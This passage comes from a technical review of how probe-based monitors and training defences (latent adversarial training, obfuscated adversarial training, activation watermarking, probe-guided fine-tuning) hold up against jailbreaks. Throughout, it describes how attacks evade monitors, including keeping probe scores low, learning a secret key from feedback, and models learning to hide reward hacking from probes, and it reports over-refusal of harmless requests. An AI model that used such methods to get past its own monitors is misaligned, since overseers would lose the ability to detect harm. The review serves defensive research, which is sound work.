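When Mosafer attacked the learned monitor on three models, the attack made them start complying with only 7%, 0% and 0% of requests. But attacks that had not targeted the learned monitor also succeeded only 0% to 13% of the time in this test. The rates look like fractions of 15 requests, so 7% and 13% would be one and two successes.

The learned monitor also raised no alarms on any of the attacks. It raised alarms on 13% and 53% of plainly harmful prompts with no attack for the two larger models, and on none for the smallest. Because it flagged none of the attacks, it can't be the reason any of them failed. The search may have failed to jailbreak the models, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the learned monitor is robust.

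Attacks aimed at the learned version set off the simplest monitor 33%, 13% and 93% of the time, which supports using several monitors. However, the attacker wasn't trying to fool both.

### Probes fitted with adversarial data

*Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, takes the more direct approach of calculating the parameters of probes at each layer from the training data, adversarial versions of it, or both. The probes can be significantly more robust than the network they read, even though the network had only standard training.

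This suggests that a network's activations can contain useful information even when an attack has made its output wrong. But a network without adversarial training is a weak baseline, and the finding concerns misclassification, where the attacker only has to cause a wrong label. A jailbreak has to evade the probe and also make a language model produce a harmful answer. The paper supports including adversarial examples in a probe's training data, but it doesn't show that repeating the process would stop new attacks.

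### Keeping part of the monitor secret

All the attackers so far could practise on the monitor or an exact copy. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* tries to prevent this with a secret key. The key generates a random direction $w_\ell$ for each monitored layer. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along $w_\ell$ when it writes a harmful answer and away from $w_\ell$ when it writes a benign one. The monitor checks an answer by measuring how closely the activations line up with the secret directions.

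An ordinary probe has no secret key. Its direction depends on how the model represents harm, so an attacker with the same model and similar data can train a similar probe. An attacker who knows everything about the watermark except its key can only practise with a key of their own. The two keys are random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so learning to evade one should do little to help the attacker evade the other.

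The paper tested watermarking against attackers who practised on a substitute. At a 1% false positive rate, they evaded every comparison monitor, including an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers, at least 79% of the time. Watermarking more than halved the evasion rate. But against four families of jailbreak that were not designed to evade the monitor, it still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers, compared with 33% to 86% for the ordinary probe. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks.

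If the key leaks, the attacker can build an exact copy of the monitor. The monitor is then just a linear score along a known direction, the kind that embedding attacks fool easily. The provider would then have to choose a new key and fine-tune the model again.

Feedback could gradually reveal the same information. The paper assumes that attackers never see the monitor's score or verdict, so they learn nothing about the key from repeated attempts. A provider reveals a verdict each time it blocks a flagged answer, and closing an account also reveals one, though more slowly. Exact scores would reveal more. A linear score over 4,096 entries has 4,096 unknown weights, so in principle 4,096 exact scores for suitably varied, known activations would determine all of them. Attackers may need far fewer, since they only have to find one prompt that works. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, attackers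 with gray-box access saw the probe's score and lowered every probe's recall.

Secrecy therefore works best when the provider reviews flagged conversations later and the user sees no reaction. But by then the user has already received the harmful answer.

### Retraining needs labelled evasions

Whatever the probe's design, the defender can only retrain it on attacks that somebody has found and labelled as harmful. Successful evasions won't be among the flagged conversations. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can do all the searching for evasions offline, so the provider may not see even the failed attempts. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 at random to find one. In practice, most labelled evasions would have to come from the defender's own red team, so the probe would learn the red team's attacks.

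RTV and MTK avoid this problem by using no jailbreaks. However, their training data describes only ordinary prompts, so a new attack doesn't fit naturally into it. After a successful attack, the defender would have to add features or layers, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

More labelled data can also expose the limits of a weak design. Zhang and colleagues expanded the training data of seven existing detectors with harmless prompts that sounded harmful. False alarms on such prompts fell for all seven, but six caught fewer attacks and the seventh caught no more than before. One detector's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

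### Which designs have faced a fresh attack?

| Design | Fresh attack on this design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score over the answer | Embedding attack | Often fooled, but harder to fool than a probe on the prompt |
| Maximum or attention over tokens | None that searches for prompts; tested on typos | Smaller losses than a linear probe |
| Refusal direction at several layers (HiddenDetect) | Text attack with full knowledge | Detection fell to 0–4% |
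| Answer probe paired with an OOD detector | Only on one of the two at a time | Each attack tended to leave the other detector working |
| RTV | Text attack with full knowledge | 7% success at a 5% false positive rate |
| MTK | Text attack with full knowledge, aimed at substitutes for the score | At most 19% calculated success on Llama 2 |
| Learned Jacobian-space monitor | Text attack | Too few successful jailbreaks to tell |
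| Activation watermarking | Text attack without the key or feedback | Evasion rate more than halved |

RTV and MTK have the best results against an attacker who knows the whole detector. Both check several layers for unusual patterns, which makes that approach the most promising for a new design. Neither has been tested against an embedding attack, the kind used in the 70-round experiment, so their lower attack success rates could be partly due to a weaker attacker.

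The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the retraining loop with an attention probe on the answer and an OOD detector that covers several layers. The attacker should target both from the first round and use embedding attacks. If the attack success rate fell over the rounds while false alarms stayed at 1%, the original loop's failure would be largely due to its probes.

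## What changes when the model is trained instead of the probe?

Training the model's weights changes the activations that a given input produces, and perhaps the model's answer. This might help when harmful activations coincide with benign ones. Refitting the probe can't help in that case, because it doesn't change which activations an attacker can produce.

Defenders have trained the model with two aims. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains it to answer safely even when its activations are perturbed. Obfuscated adversarial training (OAT) trains it so that a fixed probe still recognises harmful activations under attack. Both methods make attacks harder, but embedding attacks have succeeded against models trained with either one.

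### How latent adversarial training works

The defender first picks a layer and divides the model there. Let $f_\theta$ be the part that turns a prompt $x$ into activations at that layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into an answer. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of prompts through $f_\theta$ to get their activations.
2. With the weights fixed, search for a perturbation $\delta$ for each prompt that makes the model behave as badly as possible when added to its activations. The length of $\delta$ may not exceed a fixed bound $\epsilon$.
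3. With the perturbations fixed, adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right answer $y$ anyway.
4. Discard the perturbations and return to step 1 with a new batch.

As a formula, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the model's error. It is the min-max formula for adversarial training with one change: the attacker alters the activations instead of the input.

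The search in step 2 is short. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares its defence with LAT and gives typical LAT settings: 500 training steps, 16 search steps for each set of perturbations, and a separate perturbation of length up to 6 at the input vectors and at each of layers 8, 16 and 24.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use perturbed activations as stand-ins for inputs that nobody has found yet. They suspect that a failure which is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger by changing the activations. Real attackers usually can't edit activations, and LAT isn't mainly meant to stop those who can. Some perturbed activations don't correspond to any real input, so the model learns to withstand some attacks that can't happen. Because the perturbations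 are bounded, training also misses some possible attacks.

A toy example shows the benefit and the risk. Suppose a model refuses whenever one component of its activation exceeds 1, and plainly harmful requests have a value of 3. With $\epsilon = 2.5$, the search lowers the value to 0.5 and the model complies. The defender's update can fix this by lowering the model's threshold below 0.5, but then the model also refuses harmless requests with a value of 0.7. The update can instead raise the value for harmful requests above 3.5. The model then still answers the harmless requests, but it has to distinguish them well from harmful ones. If either fix is just enough to stop this attack, an attack that lowers the value by 4 still succeeds.

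### Any failure, or one particular failure?

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, which searches for any perturbation that makes the model's error large. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input, and measured the area under a curve that plots robustness against performance on normal data. For an image classifier facing 18 kinds of attack absent from training, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, its advantage against human-written attacks was only 1.1%.

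Casper and colleagues also found that, in some configurations, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a language model with a backdoor more likely to respond to the backdoor's trigger.

For a language model that should refuse, almost any other text counts as a large error. An untargeted search could therefore succeed by making the model write nonsense, and the defender would be training against a failure that does little harm. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, proposed targeted LAT to make the search look for a specific failure. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, and the inner search becomes

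$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\; \tilde{y}\big)$$

The perturbation now makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, and the update trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The researchers perturbed four evenly spaced layers, but only at the prompt's tokens, and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. In their comparison, untargeted LAT was about as good as this targeted method against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

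Targeted LAT was also combined with refusal training, which uses the same pairs of answers without any attack, and with adversarial training on the model's input vectors. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the combination cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training alone cut it to 13.5%, which is most of the improvement. But refusal training alone seemed to make the model more vulnerable to PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the full combination reduced it to 3.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of LAT from that of training on the input vectors.

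The combination took about 9 times as much computation as refusal training. R2D2, an older defence that searches for attack texts during training, took more than 6,500 times as much, yet on Llama-2-7B-chat the combination was at least as good as R2D2 on all but one measure. Searching over activations takes much less computation than searching over text because the search can change activations smoothly in small steps, but must change text a whole token at a time.

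Training appeared to do little damage to normal use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of benign requests. However, Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that jailbroke the trained model.

### LAT in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to make the attacks in training more varied. A targeted search produces one perturbation at a time and aims it at one prepared answer, so the model may be trained on much the same failure repeatedly. Some newer methods skip the search, including ReFAT (2025), which perturbs activations by the average benign activation minus the average harmful one. This is the reverse of the mean-difference probe's direction, and it gives the defender only one kind of perturbation.

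*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant whose search needs no harmful answers. The search looks for a set of directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ to add at an early layer, and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each causes at a later layer across many harmful requests. It maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, which is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

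The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction in the set, while keeping its answers to benign requests close to the originals. Chen and colleagues found that different directions led the model to different behaviours, such as role-play, writing code or answering in another language.

The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two rows give a harmfulness score out of 100, averaged over the model's answers to each type of jailbreak. The last row gives the model's refusal rate on harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

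| | Original model | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text suffix (GCG) | 29.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Request disguised as a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |

Targeted LAT barely helped against the coding disguise, which supports the view that its training attacks are too similar to one another. It also made the model refuse almost four times as many of these borderline requests. Sheshadri and colleagues' 99.8% compliance rate probably comes from an easier set of benign requests, so a defender should measure refusals on borderline requests too. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, target-free LAT led to more of these refusals than some competing methods did, so its advantage on borderline requests depends on the model.

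Variety seems to matter more than the number of perturbations. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 64 most dissimilar directions made it about as robust as training with all 512. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to activations explores only straight-line changes near the model's usual activations. All seven jailbreak types in their main comparison were text attacks, so the results don't show how well target-free LAT would resist an embedding attack.

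A related approach trains the activations directly. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair each plain harmful request $x$ with a jailbreak version $x'$. They train the model to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x')[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share just before the model begins to respond, usually about six. Training therefore pulls the activations for a disguised request towards those for the same request in plain words.

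They tested this on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. An attacker model trained separately against each target jailbroke the undefended models nearly 100% of the time. After consistency training, its success rate fell to near zero on three of the five. The method was less reliable against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model reads. The attacker still succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, and the defence failed on Gemma-4-E4B-it.

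Consistency training could also help a probe. An input-based probe reads activations at the last prompt token, where the training makes a jailbreak's activations resemble those of the plain request it disguises. Probes already detect plain requests well, so they might then detect the jailbreak too. Testing this would require attacking both the model and the probe.

### LAT and the probe retraining loop compared

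| | Probe retraining loop | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender updates | The probe's parameters | The model's weights, or a small set of added weights |
| What the attacker controls | The model's input, which must produce the harmful activations | The activations themselves, within a bound |
| What counts as success | The probe flags a fresh attack at a 1% false positive rate | The model answers safely under attack |
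| Cost of a round | A long search for an attack, then a quick refit | A short search, then an update to the model |
| Damage to normal use | False alarms, which the threshold can limit | Refusals of harmless requests and lower benchmark scores |

The share of requests that yield an unflagged harmful answer is $j(1-r)$, where $j$ is the jailbreak rate and $r$ is the probe's recall. LAT aims to lower $j$, while probe retraining aims to raise $r$. If the model refuses a request and the probe doesn't flag it, LAT has succeeded, but the result doesn't show how well the probe works.

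Training the model can take about as long as repeatedly retraining a probe. An embedding attack on a probe for Llama-3-8B-Instruct takes about 10 minutes, so 70 rounds would take roughly 12 hours. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT runs each took less than 12 hours on one processor. However, changing the model creates more work afterwards. The defender has to recheck the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and any probe fitted to the old activations needs at least a new threshold and probably a refit. A bad probe update is also easier to undo because it doesn't change the model's answers.

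The published results don't show which method resists attacks better. LAT's best results are against text attacks, while probe retraining failed over 70 rounds against embedding attacks. A fair comparison would test both defences against the same attacker.

### Jailbreaks of hardened models

Bailey and colleagues used embedding attacks against two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one hardened with LAT and the other with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful inputs so that it can't produce a coherent harmful answer.

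An attack that aimed only to jailbreak the Circuit Breakers model succeeded on 95% of harmful requests. Circuit Breakers' developers had reported a low success rate for embedding attacks, and Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference to their attack's stronger goal.

The researchers also fitted new monitors to each hardened model. Although this attack was not designed to evade the monitors, it lowered many of their scores, and the recall of several fell to 0%. Attacks of this kind were generally easy to detect on the original model. On the Circuit Breakers model, probes that read the answer still detected the attack, but their scores were much closer to those for benign conversations than on the original model.

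Bailey and colleagues suggest that hardening gives a model an "implicit harmfulness detector". The Circuit Breakers model must distinguish harmful activations from benign ones to disrupt only the harmful ones. A successful jailbreak has to avoid triggering this internal detector, and activations that avoid triggering it may also look harmless to an external probe. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the LAT model, which also has to respond differently to harmful and benign requests.

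This explanation is plausible, but another fits much of the same evidence. The defender fitted the probes to the hardened model's activations on plainly harmful requests, which Circuit Breakers training had disrupted. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise the disruption instead of the harm, in which case they would miss any attack that prevented the disruption. To tell the two explanations apart, the defender could fit a probe to the original model and apply it to attacks on the hardened one. If this probe detected harm, the attacks would have avoided the disruption without hiding the harm. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because hardening might have changed the activations in ways that made the probe less accurate.

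A defender shouldn't assume that a hardened model and a probe fail independently. Suppose an attack jailbreaks the model on 10% of requests and the probe fails to flag 10% of the same set of requests. If the two failures were independent, 1% of requests would yield an unflagged harmful answer. If the probe mainly misses the requests that jailbreak the model, the share could be as high as 10%.

Hardening the model helped one kind of monitor, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that reads the prompt. It caught these attacks more often on the Circuit Breakers model than on the original, probably because the training made harmful activations more unusual. But when Bailey and colleagues designed the attack to evade the monitors too, it got past all of them, including the OOD detectors, and still jailbroke the Circuit Breakers model more than 75% of the time and the LAT model more than 60%.

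### Training the model to suit the probe

OAT takes the probe into account from the start. In the probe retraining loop, the activations stay as they are and the probe adapts to them. In OAT, the probe stays fixed and the model's activations adapt to it. Bailey and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a logistic-regression probe:

1. Fit the probe on benign and plainly harmful examples, then freeze it.
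2. For each batch of harmful requests, search for an embedding attack that jailbreaks the current model and keeps the probe's score low.
3. Update the model so that the frozen probe again scores the attacked requests as harmful and benign ones as harmless.
4. Return to step 2, because the attacks have to fool the updated model.

If $D$ is the frozen probe and $R_\theta(x)$ stands for the model's activations on input $x$, step 3 lowers

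$$\ell\big(D(R_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}})),\,1\big)+\ell\big(D(R_\theta(x_{\text{benign}})),\,0\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first two terms are the same cross-entropy penalty that a defender uses to fit a probe, but here training changes the model and keeps the probe fixed. The last term is the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages changes to the model's ordinary answers.

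The experiment used 2,048 updates, with 32 search steps for each attack. The probe got steadily better at detecting attacks of this length. The harder test was a much longer search that looked for one attack to use on many requests:

| | Search steps | Time on one processor | Probe's recall at 1% FPR | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 256 | About 10 minutes | 0% | 95% |
| Model after OAT | 16,384 | About 10 hours | 0% | 35% |

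With OAT, the attacker needed 64 times as many steps and still got a weaker attack. But the probe's recall against the final attack was zero, so it was no more useful than without OAT. The share of requests that got an unflagged harmful answer fell from 95% to 35% only because the attack jailbroke the model less often.

This is surprising, since nothing in step 3 trains the model to refuse. The likely reason is that the attacker has to jailbreak the model and keep the probe's score low at the same time. Keeping the score low is harder after OAT, so the search may give up some jailbreaking success. If so, a longer search or a better method might recover it, and the 35% shouldn't be taken as an upper limit.

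Ten hours is also a small obstacle for an attacker who has the model's weights, because the attacker runs the search only once and can use the finished attack on many requests. A similar increase would matter more for text attacks on a hosted model, which the OAT figures don't cover, because the provider can limit attempts and notice an account that makes thousands of them.

The final attack ran for 512 times as many steps as the short attacks used in training. Training against longer attacks might produce a more robust model, but doubling the length of each attack would roughly double the compute needed for the search. Bailey and colleagues consider OAT promising but incomplete, and suggest measuring how the balance between attacker and defender changes as both use more compute.

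### What OAT changed inside two small models

The case study of two small Llama models mentioned earlier gives some idea of why OAT helps and why it fails. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained by a method like OAT. Each had six frozen linear probes that read the model's answers at different layers. The training added a small set of learned weights and left the original weights unchanged.

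Some of these added weights write directly into the residual stream, and their strongest output direction closely matched the probes' directions. The cosine similarity was 0.59 to 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger one, compared with around 0.02 for typical random directions in spaces of this size. The training had apparently changed the models to make harm easier for the probes to detect.

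Removing the part of the added weights that matched the probes' directions confirmed that this part helped detection. Under the weakest attack, the detection rate was about 11 percentage points lower in the smaller model and 8 points lower in the larger one than after removing a random part of the same size.

Stronger attacks overwhelmed this signal. The table gives the share of attacked harmful requests that the probes detected at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign examples. It also gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

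| Attack steps | 1B: detected | 1B: harmfulness | 3B: detected | 3B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22% | 0.68 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 2% | 0.73 | 35% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

At the largest budget, the probes detected 0 of 60 cases in each model. The two models seem to have failed in different ways. In the smaller model, the added weights pushed activations towards "harmful" at every budget, but this push was only about 1–2% as large as the change the attack caused. In the larger model, the strongest attack also made the push about 65% smaller than it was without an attack.

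Attacks that ignored the probes produced answers with a harmfulness of 0.80 to 0.85, and the probes detected all of them. So these models were easy to jailbreak, and the hard part was hiding the jailbreak from the probes. This supports the idea that the jailbreak rate fell after OAT on Llama-3-8B because the attacker had to jailbreak the model and evade the probes at once. In the small models, however, most of the loss in harmfulness disappeared with a longer search. At 256 steps, evading the probes reduced harmfulness by only 0.04 to 0.05.

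The 100% detection rate doesn't show that OAT avoids the problem seen with Circuit Breakers, where jailbreaks evaded some monitors by accident. The probes in the case study read the answer, and probes of that kind also caught those jailbreaks on the Circuit Breakers model.

Each model size had only one training run, so the difference between the two models may have nothing to do with their size. The 60 cases were 20 requests, each attacked from three random starting points, so they are less informative than 60 separate requests. The study also had no comparison model trained similarly but without attacks, so it can't show how much of the match with the probes' directions came from the adversarial part of OAT.

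## Does it help to update the probe and the model together?

OAT keeps the probe fixed while the model trains, and a long enough search still found attacks that the probe missed. A defender could instead refit the probe every time the model changes. Refitting makes the probe a much better training target, and models trained this way give far fewer harmful answers. But nobody seems to have tested such a model against an attacker who also tries to evade the probe.

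### Why a frozen probe fails as a training target

Suppose a defender wants to use a probe to make a model less harmful. The model answers some prompts, the probe scores every token of the answers, and the defender adjusts the model's weights to lower those scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, tests this method with the loss

$$L_{\text{probe}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1+z_k(a_t)\big)$$

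where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the $T$ answer tokens, and $z_k$ is the raw score from probe $k$ of $K$, positive for harmful. The loss reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. The full loss also includes a KL term like the one in OAT.

This loss doesn't measure what the model writes. Suppose harmful text scores +2 and benign text scores −2. If training shifts all activations so that every score falls by 3, harmful text scores −1 and the loss is zero, even if the answers are as harmful as before. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a new probe could separate them easily, but the frozen probe's boundary is now in the wrong place.

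In the experiments with frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe design. StrongREJECT rates how much harmful help an answer gives, from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and benign text had moved across the probe's boundary together. Resetting the threshold might have restored some of the probe's accuracy, but further training could have shifted the activations again.

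A frozen probe can work better when training doesn't backpropagate through it, because the gradient shows directly how to change the activations to lower the score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a frozen probe on Gemma-3-1B to pick the most and least toxic of five answers to each prompt, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.98. But they ran each method only once and describe the results as noisy.

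Reinforcement learning also doesn't usually train the model on the probe's gradient, since the probe only lowers the reward for an answer. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that the only evasion such a penalty encourages is writing text that the probe misjudges, such as a justification for cheating on a coding test. In their experiments, activations drifted away from what the probe could detect with or without the penalty.

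In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) disagree about the cause. They penalised Qwen3-4B whenever a probe detected cheating on coding tasks. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted later. They conclude that the penalty alone is enough to encourage the shift.

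### Refitting the probe after each model update

The September 2026 study compares frozen probes with probes that follow the model. For harmfulness, the procedure is:

1. Fit the probe on activations from 750 harmful and 750 benign answers in a public dataset.
2. Have the current model answer 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, and update a small set of added weights to lower the probe's scores on the new answers.
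3. Run the original 1,500 labelled answers through the updated model and refit the probe on their new activations.
4. Return to step 2, for up to 50 updates.

In the example above, benign text scores −5 after the shift and harmful text scores −1. A refitted probe puts its boundary halfway between them, so harmful text scores +2 again, which cancels the effect of the shift. The model can lower the loss permanently only if its answers produce activations like those of benign text, and the simplest way to do that is probably to write benign text.

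The model could also evade the probe by producing the same activations for harmful and benign text, which would leave the refitted probe with no difference to detect. The KL term makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, so the researchers also checked whether new probes could still detect harm after training.

A continuously updated probe starts from its current weights, while a retrained probe starts from scratch after every model update. The directions of both kinds rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so a probe fitted to the original model could point in the wrong direction by the end. Some of this rotation may have come from the refitting itself, because several directions can separate the same examples and a fresh fit may find a different one.

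### Harmfulness after training

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and an "abliterated" Llama 3 8B Instruct, meaning its refusal direction had been removed. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 held-out harmful requests, with no attack. The sets of 16 probes use non-linear features and flag a token if any of the 16 does.

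| Model | Probes | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 linear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 non-linear | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 linear | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 non-linear | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting the probe clearly mattered more than how it was refitted. Retraining from scratch did better with one probe on Llama and worse with 16 probes, but 40 requests are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference.

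The probes supplied the training signal, but the researchers used StrongREJECT scores to choose when to stop. They picked the step with the lowest score on a separate set of 100 prompts, among steps where the model kept at least 95% of its original performance on three general benchmarks. A defender targeting a behaviour that no outside grader can recognise would need another way to choose the stopping point.

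The trained models rarely refused harmful requests, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of answers at the selected steps with continuously updated probes. The abliterated Llama, for example, answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other answers looked compliant but contained only placeholders, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. This happens because the loss penalises activations that look harmful without specifying a good answer. The training did little damage on harmless requests that sound harmful, of which the models refused at most 6%.

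The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. The researchers asked it questions under pressure to lie and checked whether its answers contradicted what it said without pressure. Its honesty score rose from 47% to 63% with a continuously updated linear probe and to 70% with 16 non-linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, so garbled text doesn't explain the higher scores.

Removing a refusal direction raised the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76, while the continuously updated models' scores rose by at most 0.07. But further training easily undid the safety gains. Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained with 16 continuously updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model's score barely changed. A developer who adapts a probe-trained model to a new task would therefore need to recheck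 its safety, even if the new data is harmless.

### Can a new probe still detect harm?

After models were trained with continuously updated probes, linear probes fitted to them had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training.

Critics of training on a monitor worry that it will ruin the monitor. The drift that Taufeeque and colleagues observed gives this worry some support, although strong enough penalties for deception and for departing from the original model could also produce honest behaviour. Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that researchers should find out how much damage training on a monitor does.

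Nanda was more worried about regularly retrained probes than frozen ones, because repeated retraining might produce models that no probe can read easily. The September 2026 results give limited support to this worry. The best layer's AUROC was almost the same whether training used frozen, continuously updated or retrained probes, but some later layers became harder to read when the probe was retrained from scratch. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the work, had reported that a new probe could separate harmful from benign activations at every layer.

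These figures don't show how well a probe would work as a safeguard, because they don't include recall at a 1% false positive rate. The main test also used labelled answers from a dataset rather than harmful answers that an attacker had extracted from the trained model. It shows that the model still represents harmful and benign text differently when reading them, but an attack could hide that difference while the model writes a harmful answer.

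### How this differs from the probe retraining loop

These results do not show that repeated retraining works against outside attackers, because here the model's own training lowers the probe's score. Training does this in whatever way is easiest. Harmless answers also lower the score, so the process can settle on good behaviour, an outcome an attacker would never accept.

The September 2026 study also refit its probe on the same 1,500 labelled answers each time, whereas adversarial retraining adds new attacks at every refit. The probe therefore learned how the model's representation of those answers had changed, but nothing about inputs designed to fool it.

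The study tested its models with prefilling and with GCG, which searches for a text suffix. With continuously updated probes, the StrongREJECT score under prefilling was between 0.01 and 0.14, down from more than 0.70 before training. But the authors acknowledge that neither attack was adapted to the probe.

The GCG test is particularly weak evidence about the defence, because the attack made the undefended model less harmful. On the abliterated Llama before training, GCG prompts had a harmfulness score of 0.34, compared with 0.76 for plain requests.

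A stronger test would use an embedding attack that jailbreaks the trained model while keeping the score of a newly fitted probe low. Bailey and colleagues successfully used such an attack against both models hardened with LAT and models hardened with Circuit Breakers. The broken text in the September 2026 study resembles the effect of Circuit Breakers, which is a reason to expect similar weaknesses.

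### A defence that trained on fresh attacks

Mosafer tested a training defence against an attacker who targeted the monitor. The monitor was the simplest Jacobian-space version, which looks for safety-related words. The defence trained a 135-million-parameter model to refuse harmful requests and to keep the monitor's reading high on attacked prompts. Between rounds, Mosafer replaced the old attacks with new ones on the current weights. After three rounds, Mosafer attacked the defended model again.

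The monitor's reading on the new attacks was still zero, and the attack succeeded on 53% of requests, up from 27% before the defence. Mosafer repeated the training with four different weights on the monitor term. The success rate ranged from 27% to 53%, and the reading was zero every time.

The increase from 27% to 53% is a change from 4 to 8 successes out of 15, so it doesn't show that the defence made the model worse. In a larger test, the same kind of attack succeeded on 40% of 50 requests to the undefended model. An attack counted as a success if the answer merely began in a compliant way. Another model judged a sample of the undefended model's answers and rated none of them harmful.

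The training may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. The quantity it was supposed to change moved only from 0.17 to 0.15, so the model had hardly learned to keep the reading high even on the attacks it trained on. Mosafer updated the model in response to new attacks but never fitted the monitor to them.

Neither study tested a complete joint defence. The September 2026 study refitted its probes to the changing model but did not train on attacks. Mosafer trained on new attacks but used a monitor that couldn't learn from them. A defender could combine the two approaches: in each round, find new attacks on the current model and probe, add them to the probe's training data, and then update both. The added data would need to include benign requests with attacks applied to them. Otherwise, the probe could learn to recognise attacks rather than harmful use, and the model would be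 trained on that mistake.

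## When is repeated retraining useful in a deployed system?

Retraining has not yet produced a probe that withstands new attacks, but it does block attacks the provider already knows about. This helps a provider whose users mostly copy jailbreaks from one another. It does little against an attacker who can find a new attack faster than the provider can retrain the probe.

Leaving a safeguard unchanged is also risky, because attackers can adapt to it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed safeguards against jailbreak methods that learn from earlier attempts, and the attacks defeated both.

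### Hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model controls the only copy of the probe in use, so a refit protects all users against a known attack at once. Users can send only text, which rules out the embedding attacks that beat the probes in the 70-round experiment. The provider can also limit requests per account and ban accounts that keep triggering the probe.

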